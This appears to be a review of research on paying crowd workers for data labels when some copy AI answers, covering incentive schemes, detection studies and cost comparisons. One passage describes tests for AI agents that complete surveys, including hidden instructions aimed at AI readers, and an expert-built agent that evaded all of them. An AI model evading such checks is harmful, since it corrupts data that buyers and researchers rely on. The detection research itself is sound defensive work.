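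If 5% of items are sentinels and checking costs 10 cents, a bonus of $2 is enough. A labeller who checks everything earns an average of 10 cents per item, and one who accepts every suggestion earns no bonus. In the paper's model, a labeller who doesn't mind risk chooses the effort e at which

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q(e) is the chance of catching an error and c(e) is the cost of the effort. The AI's accuracy does not appear in this condition, so the bonus need not rise as the AI improves. As with ordinary known answers, though, too many sentinels leave room for too few new labels.

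To run the scheme, the buyer must control the suggestions that labellers see or have a stock of items on which the AI is known to fail. The buyer can alter correct suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial. It can also reuse real AI mistakes that earlier labellers corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply.

In the model, labellers either catch an error or accept the suggestion, which leaves out two ways to cheat. On a two-option question, someone who reverses every suggestion gets every sentinel right without reading. The buyer can prevent this by also penalising wrong answers on known items where the suggestion was correct. A labeller could also paste each item into a different AI, which would easily spot most planted errors. Using the suggesting AI's real mistakes as sentinels protects better against this, but only if the labeller's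 AI makes the same mistakes.

The experiments calculated how labellers would behave instead of observing real ones. One used survey data from the Pew Research Center to estimate how many people approved of the candidates' messages after the 2020 US election. In that experiment, the scheme, combined with a rule for choosing which items to label, reached a given precision for about 80% less money than three alternatives. On a dataset about proteins, it saved about 70%. The results show that the method can work, but not how much a real buyer would save, because the savings depend on the assumed relationship between effort and accuracy.

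### How often paid contributors use AI

Early estimates suggested that copying was common. A widely cited 2023 study of a text-summarising task estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI. Amazon has since closed that marketplace, with 30 September 2026 as the final date, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Newer estimates vary far more because they measure different things on different platforms.

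*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, run on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. The study counted people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested for AI agents that complete a whole survey on a person's behalf. The researchers also gave the same tests to 211 people in person to measure how often humans fail them.

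In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use more directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the times when they were doing studies. An AI classifier then labeled whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and its labels matched a human reader's on 88 of 100 submissions.

| Source | Platform | What they counted | Share |
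|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | People with signs of AI use | 8% of 50 |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk | People with signs of AI use | 84% of 49 |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Prolific | People who failed a test for AI agents | 6% of 200 |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | People who failed a test for AI agents | 41% of 100 |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | In person | People who failed a test for AI agents | 2.4% of 211 |
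| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% of 712,930 |

The five other platforms that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested had failure rates from 9% to 20%. The platform matters more than anything else in these figures. In the drone survey, 41% of the people on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

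The 1% figure is the best guide to ordinary work on Prolific. It may miss some chatbot use, because three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase over more than three years.

Although few submissions involved AI, 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Twenty-one of the 408 workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, so a buyer who could identify and exclude such workers would remove most of this AI use.

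Buyers of preference labels have more reason to worry than the 1% suggests. In more than half of the assisted submissions, people used AI for something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. AI use was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, and labelling for AI companies can be long and well paid. None of this research measured AI use on the platforms where those companies buy most of their labels.

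### How well detection works

Workers on Prolific risked almost nothing by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted submissions. In all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researchers made a decision about payment, they paid.

Many buyers rely on weak evidence to identify AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers, and 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Of these 44, 28 cited unusually fast work as a sign. But in the drone survey, suspected AI users tended to take longer than other people, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. Seventeen of the 44 researchers rejected the suspect work, seven withheld payment and 13 did nothing.

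Records of typing and pasting are more useful. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. This method misses anyone who retypes an AI's answer, and it can wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in another program. On Prolific, the flagged share was 8% without a request not to use AI and zero with one, but with 50 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk probably reduced AI use, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

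Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found five tests that separated people from AI agents. The tests included typing patterns, a standard bot check, questions that an AI can answer but few people can, and hidden instructions that only an AI would read. Every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one test. One product escaped detection a third of the time when a person helped it, and the tests may not catch people who only consult a chatbot.

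An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that the researchers never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would profit from using it there. That protection is weaker for expert labelling, which pays far more. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, add that agents have quickly been getting cheaper to run. They expect buyers to turn to video and eye-tracking, but warn that undocumented workers and political minorities are among those most likely to refuse. Strict checks could therefore bias the sample.

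### Paying for what the AI doesn't already know

Typing records do little to reveal AI use when the answer is a single click. About half of the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific involved choices, ratings or other restricted answers, and the platform's own AI detector covers only open-ended questions.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt peer prediction to this problem. The buyer has its own AI label the items, then applies the earlier bonus and penalty for matching answers, but only among items that the AI labeled the same way.

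Suppose the buyer's AI chose the left-hand reply on 100 items. Two labellers who copy it both choose left every time, so the bonus for matching on the same item and the penalty for matching across different items cancel, and they score zero. Two careful labellers might each choose left on 80 of the 100 items and agree with each other on 80. Their choices on different items would match 68% of the time, so they score 0.12 per item (0.80 − 0.68). Their score is positive because they tend to disagree with the AI on the same items.

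The method works less well if labellers copy a different AI from the buyer's, because they may share mistakes that the buyer's AI does not make. In tests with two sets of subjective labels and five AI models, people's answers were more strongly related to one another than the AI's were when the buyer and the copiers used the same model. Of the methods compared, this one was the most reliable at finding simulated cheats in mixed crowds. It can still miss someone who reads the items but blends their own answers with an AI's. It also pays nothing to honest people whose views always match the AI's, although a buyer who already has the AI's labels has little use for theirs.

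### When a human label is worth its price

For many classification tasks, the buyer may be better off with AI labels from the start. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI labels for detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, and GPT-5.2 labels cost about a tenth of a cent. The researchers trained four small language models on either 3,800 human labels, for $316, or about 25,000 AI labels, for $28. The AI labels gave better results with three of the four models. With 3,800 labels from each source, the results were mostly about equal, so the AI's main advantage was that the buyer could afford more labels.

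The AI labels had faults that an average score does not show. Models trained on them were more often very confident when they were wrong, so a moderator who reviewed only the cases the model was unsure about would miss more errors. GPT-5.2 also marked far more comments about border control as hostile than people did.

A human label is worth buying if the errors it prevents would cost the buyer more than the extra price. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of items and a careful person on 4%. If a human label costs 8.3 cents and an AI label costs 0.1 cents, the human label is worth buying only if each error costs the buyer more than about $1.37.

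The buyer can also send people only the items on which the AI is unsure. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides items among a fast AI, a slower reasoning model and human experts, and reports a 79% lower cost while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends that people check a share of items equal to the AI's error rate plus a margin, because the AI does not always detect its own mistakes. With a 10% margin, models trained on the corrected labels performed almost as well as they could on four of six datasets. Rewarding people for checking also costs less when they are sent the doubtful items, because the AI is wrong more often on those.

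### Information that only people have

An AI can write a fluent review of a shampoo, but it "has never used it", as Tchernichovski and Jacoby note. It also has no first-hand knowledge of whether an explanation helped a particular user or how a joke struck them. In the drone survey, requests for operators to delete their data were nearly three times as common in people's answers as in suspected AI answers, which also resembled one another more. A buyer who wants to know the range of opinion therefore needs people, but one who wants its own written standards applied to millions of replies may not need them.

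Even then, the buyer can use AI labels to make an estimate from a small human sample more precise. Suppose an AI labels 10,000 comparisons and favours reply A in 70% of them. People label a random 500 of these, disagree with the AI on 10%, and favour reply A less often than the AI does, by 8 percentage points. Subtracting those 8 points from 70% gives an estimate that people would favour reply A in 62% of all the comparisons. Its standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points from the 500 human labels alone. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* uses a correction of this kind.

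The buyer also needs human labels to measure how good the AI is. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a statistical test by Calderon and colleagues that uses a limited number of human labels to decide whether an AI can replace human labellers. If the AI agrees with human labels on 90% of all items, a sample of 400 items estimates that rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

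The sample is useful only if the labels come from people. If 30% of them are copies of the AI's answers, the agreement appears to be 93%, and the AI looks better than it is. Collecting more labels in the same way would not correct this. But because 400 labels are enough, the buyer can afford to pay well for them and supervise the people doing the work.
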